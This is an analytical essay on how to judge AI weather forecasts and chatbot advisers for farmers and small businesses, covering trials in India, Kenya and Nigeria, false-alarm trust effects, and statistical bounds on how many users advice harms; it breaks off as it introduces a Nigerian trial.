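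Supporters of the programme point out that it cost very little. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-directs the Chicago initiative behind the forecasts, estimates that they probably generate more than 100 dollars for farmers per dollar the government spends. At a total cost of about 2.7 cents per farmer, that requires an average gain of only 2.70 dollars. Such a gain is plausible and far smaller than a doubling of income, but it is too small for any survey to detect. The estimate therefore depends on trials such as the one in Telangana, and on the assumption that the AI forecasts are about as good as those tested in the trials.

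The India Meteorological Department and two other public institutes have since built a similar system, an AI-enabled model described in Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. It gives probabilistic forecasts up to four weeks ahead for more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states, and Telangana's agriculture department plans to send them to farmers as texts, voice notes and images. The research group Development Innovation Lab-India will evaluate the service.

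The 2026 season, when forecasters feared that El Niño would reduce the rains, is a harder test for local forecasts than a normal one. Scoring them fairly means comparing each sub-district's stated probabilities with the date its own rains began, and checking whether they did better than the local base rate. The date the monsoon reached Kerala is almost no help in judging a forecast for a sub-district in Telangana. A shortage of rain over the whole season is little help either, because the rains can start on time and then fail. A farmer who hears a correct forecast of the start and then loses the crop to drought in August is in much the same position as the Telangana farmers who lost theirs to the flood.

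### Learning to ignore a good forecast

The cost-loss model assumes a user who knows how reliable the forecast is. Real farmers have to learn this from experience, and a few seasons may mislead them about it. *What Is the True Value of Forecasts?* (Millner, 2009) instead models a user who learns from experience and becomes more or less likely to use the forecast depending on how well it has worked for her. The usual calculation of the forecast's value is then an upper limit on what she will actually gain.

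The sowing farmer who would lose 20 dollars by waiting shows how this can happen. Her habit is to wait every year. If she follows the yes/no messages instead, she saves 20 dollars in the 56 percent of years when the service correctly gives no warning. In 38 percent of years there is a warning and she waits, as she would have anyway. In the remaining 6 percent the service misses a dry spell, and she ends up 80 dollars worse off than if she had waited. On average she gains 6.40 dollars a year.

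One miss wipes out the savings from four good years. With a 6 percent chance of a miss each year, about 27 percent of such farmers will have had at least one after five years (1 − 0.94^5), and none of them will have saved money overall. Judging by her own field, a farmer in that position would be sensible to stop following the advice, even though the service would save her money in the long run, while a luckier neighbour would recommend it.

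False alarms can also do harm by making people less likely to obey later warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the cost-loss model. A service that takes it into account should be more certain before it warns anyone.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. The forecaster in the cost-loss example gave a dry spell a probability of 2, 25, 33 or 90 percent, depending on the year. The service has to choose the lowest probability at which it will send a warning. Suppose the farmer sows early unless a warning persuades her to wait, and the share of warnings she ignores equals the share that have been false alarms. If half have been false alarms, she ignores half.

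| Service warns when the chance is at least | Warnings in 100 years | False alarms | Yearly expense if she obeys every warning | Yearly expense if false alarms cost trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58 | 29 | $12.60 | $21.30 |
| 33% | 38 | 14 | $13.60 | $19.60 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | $16.00 | $17.40 |

If she obeys every warning, the service should warn when the chance of a dry spell reaches 25 percent, close to her cost-loss ratio of 20 percent. If false alarms erode her trust, that policy is the worst of the three and costs her more than the 20 dollars she would pay by waiting every year. The best policy in that case is to warn only when a dry spell is almost certain, although this leaves 12 dry spells in 100 years without a warning. Scoring the service on how many dry spells it catches would then encourage it to warn more often, which would leave her worse off.

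The rule for how fast trust declines is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Olivetti and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they added declining trust to their comparison of European forecasts. Evidence from Telangana suggests that farmers can be more discerning than the rule implies. At the end of the 2022 season, farmers who had lost crops to the flood rated their trust in the forecast at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 6.8 among those who had not. They seem to have understood that the forecast was about the start of the rains, and not to have blamed it for the flood. Their trust had also risen over the season, but the only forecast they had seen was correct.

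Sending a probability avoids some of this trouble, because a dry year after a forecast of a 25 percent chance of rain doesn't make the sender look wrong. Whether farmers can use probabilities is a separate question.

### People and medical chatbots

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user tells it, so the user can weaken the advice before receiving it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations written by doctors. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

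When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases and the right course of action in about 56 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45 percent. These people did no better than the control group.

In the conversations, people often left out symptoms that mattered, and the models named a relevant condition only about 70 percent of the time. Many users then failed to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions, or did not pass it on. The drop from 95 percent to 70, about two-fifths of the total loss, occurred because the models did not name a relevant condition, and the rest occurred after they had.

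The participants read about an imaginary illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or pay closer attention to the reply. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking for missing details. But more medical knowledge would not have helped these users much, since the models already had nearly all the knowledge the task required. When the researchers had language models play the patients, they did better than the human participants, so testing a chatbot on simulated patients would have made it look safer than it was.

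DG-EVAL and KrishokChat test farm chatbots by grading the model's reply to a written question, so they don't measure how well farmers do when they use one. A farmer who sends a blurred photo of a leaf and doesn't mention last year's herbicide may get a much worse answer than the test suggests. He may also misremember a good answer by the time he reaches the shop.

Before running a full field trial, developers could test whether a chatbot improves farmers' decisions. They could show a few hundred farmers a diseased plant or a description of a field, let half of them use the chatbot and half their usual sources, such as a neighbour or a dealer, and have agronomists judge what each farmer decides to buy and spray. The test would take days instead of seasons and put no crop at risk.

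## Do average gains hide people made worse off?

A service can improve the average decision and still leave some users worse off. In Telangana, average investment barely changed because the forecast led some farmers to plant more and others to plant less. Average profit can hide losses in the same way. The best evidence comes from a trial of an AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

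*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 Kenyan business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Each had completed three surveys about their sales and profits before joining. They ran food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and cybercafes. The median owner was 26, had been in business for a year and had a college degree. Monthly profits ranged from about 15 dollars near the bottom to about 340 near the top.

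In August 2023 the researchers randomly gave about half of the owners free use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They had instructed it to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money, avoid costly solutions and answer each question with three to five strategies. Owners could type a number to read more about a strategy. The researchers warned them that the advice might be wrong and urged them to think carefully about what to follow.

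The other owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier studies had found that people rarely use such guides, so the guides served as a placebo. Without a placebo, owners with the assistant might have reported better results simply because somebody had tried to help them.

The researchers surveyed the owners four more times over the next two months about their weekly and monthly sales and profits. They combined the answers into one index and, as they had planned in advance, compared owners who had started above and below the median.

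| Owners | Effect of the assistant (SD) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |
| Stronger half minus weaker half | +0.27 | +0.06 to +0.48 |

The average effect could easily be zero. In the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*), the assistant made the weaker half of businesses do nearly 10 percent worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15 percent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After correction for the number of main effects tested, the loss and the gap between the halves remain significant at the 5 percent level, but the gain does not. Profits vary much more among successful businesses, which makes their average harder to estimate.

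There are also reasons for caution about the loss. Owners reported their own sales and profits, and two months is a short time to judge advertising, which costs money before it brings in customers. The researchers had planned four versions of the index but set aside the two that used a logarithmic scale, which gave the weakest results. Their reason was sound, because such scales react strongly to businesses that report zero income, but a reader who cares most about proportional losses among the smallest businesses might have preferred those versions.

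Before the trial, 38 percent of the control group had been using ChatGPT at least once a week, according to the published appendix, so the trial did not simply compare AI with no AI. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 80 percent of owners had never used any generative AI. The two figures can't both be right, and the appendix's is better documented.

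### Bad questions or bad choices

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that the weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this explanation in a later version that year. The weaker and stronger owners had sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar advice, and a model trained on the text of their questions did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

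The published explanation is that stronger and weaker owners chose differently from the same advice. The median owner who used the assistant received 15 suggestions. Stronger owners described changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power during blackouts. Weaker owners turned more often to discounts and advertising. In the appendix by Otis and colleagues, 41 percent of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points.

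This fits the losses, but it doesn't prove that discounts and advertising caused them. Among the stronger owners without the assistant, 55 percent mentioned discounts or advertising, a slightly higher share than among the weaker owners who had it. Either the weaker owners used these tactics badly, or something else hurt them. The researchers found the pattern by searching the text after the trial, and none of the seven explanations they had planned to test by survey received clear support.

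The appendix includes two conversations that show how the choices might differ. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised his prices after his supplier did, and he was losing customers. The assistant suggested smaller quantities, a free litre with every ten and occasional "buy one get one free" offers. The free litre alone would cut his price per litre by 9 percent when his costs had just gone up. The assistant never asked what he paid for milk or what he charged. It later suggested selling other dairy products. He tried, but he couldn't find a reliable supplier and heard that customers disliked the new products. After he reported that yogurt had failed, the assistant suggested making cheese.

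One owner from the stronger half, who ran a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, argued with the assistant. When it suggested unusual dishes, he replied that they would cost more to prepare and might scare off low-income customers. He asked how many customers he might lose, and the assistant said this was hard to quantify. He tried one special meal, which brought in fair returns, and asked the assistant before changing the whole menu. When it told him to collect feedback, he pointed out that many of his customers were passengers who might never return.

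These are two conversations out of hundreds, and nobody knows how either business would have done without the assistant. But they show that a list of options leaves the hardest part of the work to the owner. The weaker group had losses despite the general warning at the start.

Developers have released far more capable models since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A newer one would be more likely to ask the milk seller about his costs before suggesting a discount, which could reduce the harm. But the published paper attributes the harm to the owners' judgement, so a better model would help the weaker owners only if it gave them fewer bad options or helped them choose. No trial has yet tested this.

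### Why a trial cannot count the people harmed

Dividing the owners at the median revealed a loss that the overall average had hidden, but the average for each half can hide differences too. Some weaker owners may have gained, and some stronger owners may have lost. The fraction harmed is the share of users who ended up worse off with the advice than they would have been without it. Even a perfect trial usually can't measure it.

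Suppose a large randomized trial finds that crops fail on 20 percent of farms without an advisory service and on 15 percent with it. Each farmer belongs to one of four groups. Her crop would fail either way, survive either way, fail only without the advice (she is saved), or fail only with it (she is harmed). Researchers see what happens to each farmer with the advice or without it, never both, so they can't tell which group she is in.

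Let a be the share of farmers whose crops fail with or without the advice, s the share whose crops the advice saves, and h the share whose crops fail because of it. Without the advice, crops fail for the first two groups, so a + s = 20 percent. With it, they fail for the first and third, so a + h = 15 percent. Subtracting shows that s is 5 points larger than h, but with three unknowns and only two equations, h can be anything from 0 to 15 percent.

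| Fail either way | Saved | Harmed | Survive either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| 7% | 13% | 8% | 72% |
| 0% | 20% | 15% | 65% |

All three rows would give the same trial results. A larger trial would estimate the 20 and the 15 more precisely, but it would not show which row is correct.

For any such trial, write p₀ for the failure rate without the advice and p₁ for the rate with it. The range is

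max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The lower limit holds because failures can't rise unless the advice harms somebody. The upper limit holds because every harmed farmer fails with the advice and would have survived without it, so the harmed can't outnumber either the farmers who fail with the advice or those who would survive without it. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these limits are the tightest that such data allow. Researchers can determine the exact fraction harmed only if, for every type of person, the outcome is certain either with the advice or without it.

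This also affects a farmer who goes to court. In the earlier example, sowing advice raised severe losses from 10 farmers in 100 to 15. The advice caused one in three of those losses only if it saved nobody. Without that assumption, it could have harmed anywhere from 5 to 15 farmers in 100, and so caused anywhere from a third to all of the losses. One in three is the lowest estimate, but a farmer would still need evidence that the true share was higher.

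Harm is sometimes plain in a single case without any trial, as it was with Mr Wu's sesame.

### How baseline data narrow the range

Researchers can narrow the range with information they collected before the trial. Suppose a fifth of the farms are on land that floods, and the failure rates are as follows.

| Land | Share of farms | Fail without advice | Fail with advice | Least possible harmed | Most possible harmed |
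|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods often | 20% | 90% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Higher ground | 80% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| All farms | 100% | 20% | 15% | 1% | 5% |

The overall failure rates are still 20 percent without the advice and 15 percent with it, but the range for the fraction of farms harmed has shrunk from 0–15 percent to 1–5 percent. On the flood-prone land, only a tenth of crops would have survived without the advice, so the advice can't have killed more than a tenth. On higher ground, the failure rate was 1.25 percentage points higher with the advice, so the advice must have harmed at least 1.25 percent of farms there. The overall limits are the averages of the limits in each group, weighted by size.

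Kallus applied this to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. Replacing private with public counselling would have slightly raised the share of people in work after six months. Without background data, Kallus couldn't rule out that the change would harm nobody. Adding those data raised the lower limit on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. This means some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling, though the data can't identify them.

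The range often remains wide. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) examines an HIV trial in which the share of patients whose immune-cell counts improved was 12 percentage points higher with a combination of two drugs than with one drug alone. The overall results were consistent with the combination harming anywhere from 0 to 43.6 percent of patients. Background data narrowed this to between 0.4 and 31.8 percent, and sampling error could still account for the 0.4. Liang and Wu also prove that dividing patients into four groups is enough to get the tightest range. Researchers predict how likely each patient is to have a good or bad result with and without the treatment, then group patients by which of these four predictions is most certain.

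Some statisticians get a single figure by assuming, for example, that a person's result with the treatment and her result without it are unrelated once her background is known. Liang and Wu object that no data can test that assumption, so a precise figure based on it is unreliable. A range is less satisfying, but a provider can't narrow it by choosing a convenient assumption.

Researchers have also begun to study how the harm happens. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives separate bounds on the harm a treatment causes directly and the harm it causes through an intermediate step. For the Kenyan owners, this might separate losses that came through discounts from other losses, if the researchers could estimate the average effect along each route.

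For outcomes such as profit, which can take any value, Kallus gives a similar lower limit. If the share of owners earning less than some amount is 6 percentage points higher with an adviser than without one, the adviser must have harmed at least 6 percent of owners. In Kenya, weaker owners with the assistant reported lower performance than those without it across most of the range. If their average really fell, the assistant harmed at least some of them. The true share harmed could be much larger than any such minimum, and it could include owners in the stronger half.

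### Worse off than what?

Even if researchers knew how every farmer would have fared with and without the advice, they would still have to decide what counts as harm. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) gives two definitions. Counterfactual harm happens when a person's result is worse than it would have been without the treatment. Interventionist harm happens when a person gets a treatment that was expected to do worse than the alternative for people like her, given what was known beforehand.

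They link the interventionist definition to the medical ethics principle that doctors owe patients a standard of due care. When two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard, although some patients would have done better on the other. For farming, the question becomes whether the advice was worse than a fair standard of advice. Advice can be harmful under either of the two definitions without being harmful under the other.

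| Case | Worse than without the advice? | Worse than a fair standard of advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Wu sprays a herbicide that kills his sesame | Yes | Yes |
| A farmer who would have waited sows on a well-calibrated 90 percent forecast of steady rain and loses her seedlings | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's remedy saves half of a diseased crop, when any agronomist would have saved all of it | No | Yes |

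Counterfactual harm matches how a farmer thinks about her own loss. But almost every useful service causes some of it, because even the best forecast sometimes persuades someone who would have done better ignoring it. Interventionist harm is easier to measure, since a trial shows the average result for each group, but it is hard to decide how finely to divide people. In the flooding example, a service that sends everyone the same message looks harmless until somebody compares farms by land type. After that, continuing to send it to farms on higher ground is harmful by either definition. A provider could therefore appear less harmful by not collecting data on land type.

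Counting the people harmed can also give inconsistent rankings. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example that compares three options for tuberculosis, scoring outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
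| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for a sixth |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. After two trials, the doctor has switched from no treatment to weak antibiotics, even though no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds of patients. The average score is 3.5 for all three options, so ranking by averages would not produce a cycle. An agency that compares a text service, a chatbot and a hotline by the number of farmers each one harms could have the same problem.

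Part of the disagreement is about whether destroying a crop is worse than failing to save one. In the example where failures fall from 20 to 15 percent, the service saves h + 5 farmers in 100 and harms h. If each harmed farmer counts w times as much as each saved one, the net benefit is

(h + 5) − w × h = 5 − (w − 1) × h

When w is 1, the unknown h drops out, and the trial's 5 points are enough to judge the service. When w is 2, the service is worthwhile only if it harms fewer than 5 farmers in 100, which the basic trial can't establish. With the data on flooding, h is at most 5, so even when w is 2 the service would at worst break even.

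Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that a doctor's duty to "first, do no harm" implies a w above 1, because withholding a fatal treatment and giving a life-saving one each save a life. Similarly, a household that has lost its crop has the same amount to eat whatever the cause. But a harmed farmer would have kept her crop if she had never trusted the service, and people generally hold an adviser more responsible for a loss it caused than for one it failed to prevent. That seems a good reason for a w somewhat above 1, especially when the farmer did not ask for the advice. A very high w, though, would rule out services that save many more crops than they destroy. If w is 4, a service that saves seven crops for every two it destroys would fail the test.

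Replying to critics who wanted to keep counterfactual reasoning, Sarvet and Stensrud argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that people who use either definition will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The controversy is over the value of w.

### When the average is the wrong target

A count of the people harmed gives the same weight to a farmer who loses one sack of maize and a farmer who loses the field. Averages include the size of a loss, but not its effect on the household. Consider a household that earns 100 a season and needs 60 for food, seed and debt payments. Advice from a service raises that income by 20 nine times in ten and lowers it by 50 one time in ten. Average income rises from 100 to 113 (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 50), but in one season out of ten the household earns 50, which is less than it needs.

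Economists often represent ordinary caution by modelling utility as the logarithm of income. By that measure, the gamble is as good as a certain income of about 110, so the household should take it. Relative utility value, which relies on functions of this kind, could therefore favour advice that sometimes leaves a family hungry. To prevent that, the evaluator has to assume extreme caution or include the household's minimum needs in the calculation.

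The British economist A. D. Roy did the latter in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), an article about investors. He assumed that people want above all to avoid disaster, meaning any result below some level d, and so choose the option that makes disaster least likely. If an investor knows only an option's average m and its standard deviation σ, the chance of disaster can't exceed

σ² / (m − d)²

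so Roy's rule is to choose the option with the highest (m − d)/σ. For the household, m is 113, d is 60 and σ is 21, so the formula limits the chance of disaster to 16 percent, while the actual chance is 10 percent. Without the advice it is zero, so a household that puts safety first should refuse.

A household that puts safety first may still take a risk. The same advice, with an average gain of 13, suits some households and not others.

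| Income without advice | Income with advice | Chance of falling below 60 without advice | Chance with advice | Safety-first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 or 0 | 100% | 10% | Follow |
| 100 | 120 or 50 | 0% | 10% | Refuse |
| 120 | 140 or 70 | 0% | 0% | Follow, since it is safe and pays more |

The household with 50 is already short and has good reason to gamble, while the one with 100 has enough now and could lose it by gambling. The top row also shows a weakness in the rule, which treats an income of 0 as no worse than an income of 59. A family that can get through a season on 50 by selling a goat may not survive a season with no income.

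In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), a study of farmers in colonial Burma and Vietnam, the American political scientist James Scott argued that families with barely enough to live on developed a subsistence ethic, in which a reliable minimum mattered more than a high average. They judged landlords and tax collectors less by how much they took than by whether enough was left after a bad harvest. A fixed rent could therefore seem more unjust than a rent that was higher on average but fell when the harvest failed. By this standard, a service that raises average income while pushing some families below the minimum has failed those families, even if the ones who gained could in theory compensate them.

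### The case for taking good bets

Many economists would reply that refusing good average bets is one of the things that keep people poor. The household that turns down the advice gives up 13 a season, or 130 over ten seasons, which is more than a year's income if it has one harvest a year. With that money it could have bought a pump or paid off a loan, which would have made a bad season easier to bear. Samuel Popkin disputed Scott's account along these lines in *The Rational Peasant* (1979), arguing that peasants do invest and gamble when they expect to gain.

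The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If the household has no savings and follows the advice for ten seasons, it has a 65 percent chance of falling short at least once (1 − 0.9^10). But it falls short by only 10, and a single good season brings an extra 20, which is enough to cover two bad seasons if the household saves it. Most of the danger is in the first season, when the chance of a shortfall is 10 percent.

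If gains and losses are proportional to the land involved, the household can follow the advice on four-fifths of its field and carry on as usual on the rest. In a good season it earns 116. In a bad one it earns 60, which is just enough. Its average gain is 10.4, four-fifths of what it would gain by following the advice on the whole field. The Kenyan and Rwandan programmes used a version of this approach when they told farmers to try lime on a small area first, and a chatbot that told a farmer to spray one strip would be doing the same.

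This works only if the household knows roughly how much it could lose. The household in the example knows that the worst outcome is a loss of 50, but a farmer who asks a chatbot about a new herbicide doesn't know the worst outcome. Some choices also can't be divided, such as whether to take a loan or sell a cow. The economists' argument is therefore weaker for advice that could wipe out a season's income than for advice with known and limited losses, even when both have the same average gain.

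A safety-first criterion is easier to measure in practice than the fraction of people harmed. A randomized trial can measure the share of households that fall below a stated need, with and without the advice, because each share depends on only one group. The Odisha trial of voice advice came close to this when it counted the farmers who lost more than half of their crop.

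## Should a farmer hear a probability or an instruction?

A family with savings and a family one bad harvest from hunger may be right to respond differently to the same forecast. This is the main argument for giving farmers probabilities and leaving the decision to them. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, who built the forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent out in 2025, state it as a theorem in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026). If the probabilities are well calibrated, no farmer does worse on average by hearing them than by hearing a yes/no message based on them, because she can always apply the sender's cut-off herself.

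Many people who design farm services disagree, arguing that a farmer with little schooling needs to hear what to do because a percentage is easy to misread. Farmers sometimes ask for much the same thing. PxD's *Scaling Insights* (2025) reports that farmers consulted by researchers about India's 2024 monsoon messages wanted precise dates and short, simple texts. The Innovation Commission thinks forecasts would probably bring larger gains if they came with farm advice. It cites a pest alert for potato growers in Bangladesh, which led them to spend 8 percent more on fertiliser and harvest 7 percent more. This is evidence for sending an alert, but not that an alert works better than giving the odds of an outbreak.

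### The farmer an instruction assumes

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a dry spell, which would destroy 100 dollars of seed for a farmer who sows early. A service that tells everyone to wait assumes that waiting costs each farmer less than 30 dollars, while one that tells everyone to sow assumes that it costs them more. Either instruction treats all users as if they had the same cost-loss ratio.

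| Cost of waiting | Better choice at 30% | Average loss if told to wait | Average loss if told to sow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wait | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | Wait | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | Sow | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | Sow | 50 | 0 |

The instruction does no harm when everyone's ratio falls on the same side of the probability. If the chance of a dry spell were 95 percent, almost every farmer should wait, and the number would add little. Likewise, nobody gains by spraying Mr Wu's herbicide, fomesafen, over a whole field of sesame, so "don't" is a complete answer. "Spray one strip first" is also a good instruction for almost anyone, because little is lost if it goes wrong. The dispute is about the middle of the range, where the right choice depends on each farmer's circumstances, which the sender doesn't know.

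The theorem also depends on farmers understanding the probability. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agency that announces a 90 percent chance of rain. Farmers take this to mean heavy rain and spend money protecting their fields from floods, when it may mean only that a drizzle is almost certain.

In the cost-loss example, the farmer who would lose 50 dollars by waiting has an average yearly expense of 22 dollars if he uses the probabilities well and 25 dollars if he follows the yes/no messages. Suppose some farmers like him treat any probability of 25 percent or more as a warning and wait. Their average expense rises to 30 dollars, no better than having no forecast. If more than three in eight make this mistake, the yes/no messages serve the group better. The mistake doesn't raise the expense of a farmer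 who would lose 20 dollars by waiting, because she should wait at 25 percent anyway.

Misunderstanding also makes it unreliable to judge a forecast by counting changed decisions, which is much easier than measuring profits. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues show that the number of farmers who change a decision because of a forecast is a lower bound on the number who benefit, provided that the forecast is well calibrated and accounts for what farmers already know, and that farmers understand it. When farmers misunderstand the forecast, the count can include people who changed a decision without benefiting, such as those who dug drains against a drizzle.

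An instruction based on a forecast needs evidence beyond the forecast's accuracy. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues propose that evaluators review and score the exact text farmers will receive, because a model can be skilful across its full set of probabilities and useless once they are reduced to a single date. They add that a good forecast doesn't prove that the advice based on it is good. Whoever sends the advice should show that it works better than what a farmer, who knows her own land, would do with the forecast alone.

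### Experiments with stated odds

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, published the best-known experiments on this question in 2012. The experiments dealt with frost on roads rather than crops. Participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature forecast. Advice on whether to salt did not help by itself, but advice and probabilities together worked best.

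*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews this research and presents it as good news that ordinary people can use probabilities. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, a dissertation Joslyn supervised, Grounds used the same road-salting task to test whether everyone can use probabilities equally well. That question matters much more for smallholders than for the usual volunteers in psychology experiments.

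The most useful evidence from farmers comes from a study of coffee growers in Karnataka, in southern India. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) had 1,212 growers play two games for small sums of money. In one, the farmer advised a tea seller, who sells more when it rains, which of two villages to visit. The chance of rain might be 60 percent in one village and 90 percent in the other. Most farmers chose correctly, according to PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024).

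In the other game, farmers decided whether to irrigate coffee before it flowered or count on rain, once with no forecast and again with a randomly chosen probability of rain. When the forecast gave a 10 percent chance of rain, about 13 percent of farmers changed their original choice. The researchers estimated that raising the probability to 90 percent increased that share by about 53 percentage points. In a similar decision about fertiliser, the increase was about 24 points.

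The games don't test the theory's central claim, though. A good choice earned five points and a bad one lost five, so every player had the same threshold of 50 percent. The results show whether farmers can tell a likely event from an unlikely one, but not whether a farmer with a lot to lose will act at 15 percent while her neighbour waits for 60.

The growers were also better educated than many smallholders. About 41 percent had at least a higher secondary education, and 69 percent had access to a smartphone.

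PxD and the Coffee Board of India then sent real forecasts by voice call to more than 27,000 growers. They randomly assigned villages to hear either a probability or only an amount. According to PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers*, one group heard "There is a 60% chance of 1 inch or more rain", followed by the median forecast of 1.3 inches, and the other heard "1.3 inches of rain is expected". Farmers who heard the probability trusted the service more, were more likely to make it their main source of forecasts and formed more precise expectations of the weather. PxD, which helps to run the service, published no figures with this summary, and these outcomes do not include harvests.

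The design is a sensible compromise between the two camps. The sender chooses the event that matters for that month's work, and the farmer chooses how likely it has to be before she acts. In July, for example, growers need to know whether rain will exceed 2.5 inches, because rain up to that amount suits their pest control, but they need to take precautions if there is more.

Some villages received a recommended action along with the forecast, with or without the probability. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the dispute directly with farmers. Surendra and colleagues left those comparisons to a companion paper, and PxD's summary doesn't include them.

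### After a false alarm

After a forecast of rain that didn't come, the Karnataka farmers were 15 percent less likely to answer the next call. (PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers* gives the drop as 4.5 percent, which may be the same result in percentage points.) Farmers who had heard probabilities reacted in much the same way as those who had heard only an amount, although in principle a probability should protect a service's reputation.

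Growers without irrigation, growers of the more weather-sensitive arabica and the most risk-averse growers pulled back the most. They probably have the most to gain from a forecast. A false alarm put farmers off about a third less if their first forecasts had been right.

Explaining probability to farmers had limited benefits. Farmers who watched a training video did better in the games at first, but the improvement shrank once they had experienced false alarms. In the real service, some villages received six extra calls over two months explaining that an 80 percent chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten. The calls softened farmers' reaction to wrong forecasts but made them 3 percent less likely to answer any call, including those with ordinary farming advice. Surendra and colleagues suspect that people were tired of the calls.

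### How India's monsoon messages put it

The Telangana farmers in the 2022 trial heard a forecast date together with its record over 50 years. In 2024 the ministry texted 850,000 farmers in the same state a nine-day range for the start of the rains, about 40 days ahead, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. Farmers can see from a range that the date is uncertain, but not how often the rains start outside it. They had asked for the forecast's past accuracy as well as a precise date. They were right to want both, because without the track record they can't judge how far to rely on the date.

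The 2025 forecasts gave a probability for each of the next four weeks, and the ministry sent new ones every week. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* reports that farmers liked knowing the odds. PxD tested the wording with farmers over several rounds.

The forecasters put much of their work into making the probability mean what a farmer would take it to mean. They defined the start of the monsoon as the first wet spell not followed by a long dry spell within 30 days, since that is when it is safe to sow. Farmers in focus groups said they didn't think of April or May rain as the monsoon, so the forecasters counted only rain that fell after the monsoon had reached Kerala.

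They also had to account for what farmers could see for themselves. Historical records for one part of southern India put the chance of the rains starting in the week after 26 June at 9 percent, because in most years they have already started by then. If they haven't, the chance is 42 percent. A farmer still waiting for rain who took the 9 percent at face value would have been better off with no message.

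The weak point was delivery. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the weather service declared the monsoon, which could happen after the rains had started by the farming definition. Of the 28 areas that received forecasts, each about 200 kilometres across, seven had rains that started before the first message went out. Five more got a message one to three days after the rains began. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues reasonably left these messages out when they scored the model. But for farmers in those areas, a forecast that the rains were still to come was wrong.

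We don't yet know whether farmers understood the odds. *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists understanding of probability among the outcomes of the Odisha voice-call experiment, but no results are out. According to published figures from 339 people, 90 percent of farmers found the 2024 texts useful and 89 percent wanted more, but this measures appreciation rather than understanding.

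### A trial of risk advice in Nigeria

The only trial so far to study this question among users of an AI chatbot began in northern Nigeria in 2026. The researchers, who work at CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat research centre, registered it in June (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*). The trial covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, and a computer assigned 60 villages to each of four versions of the service.

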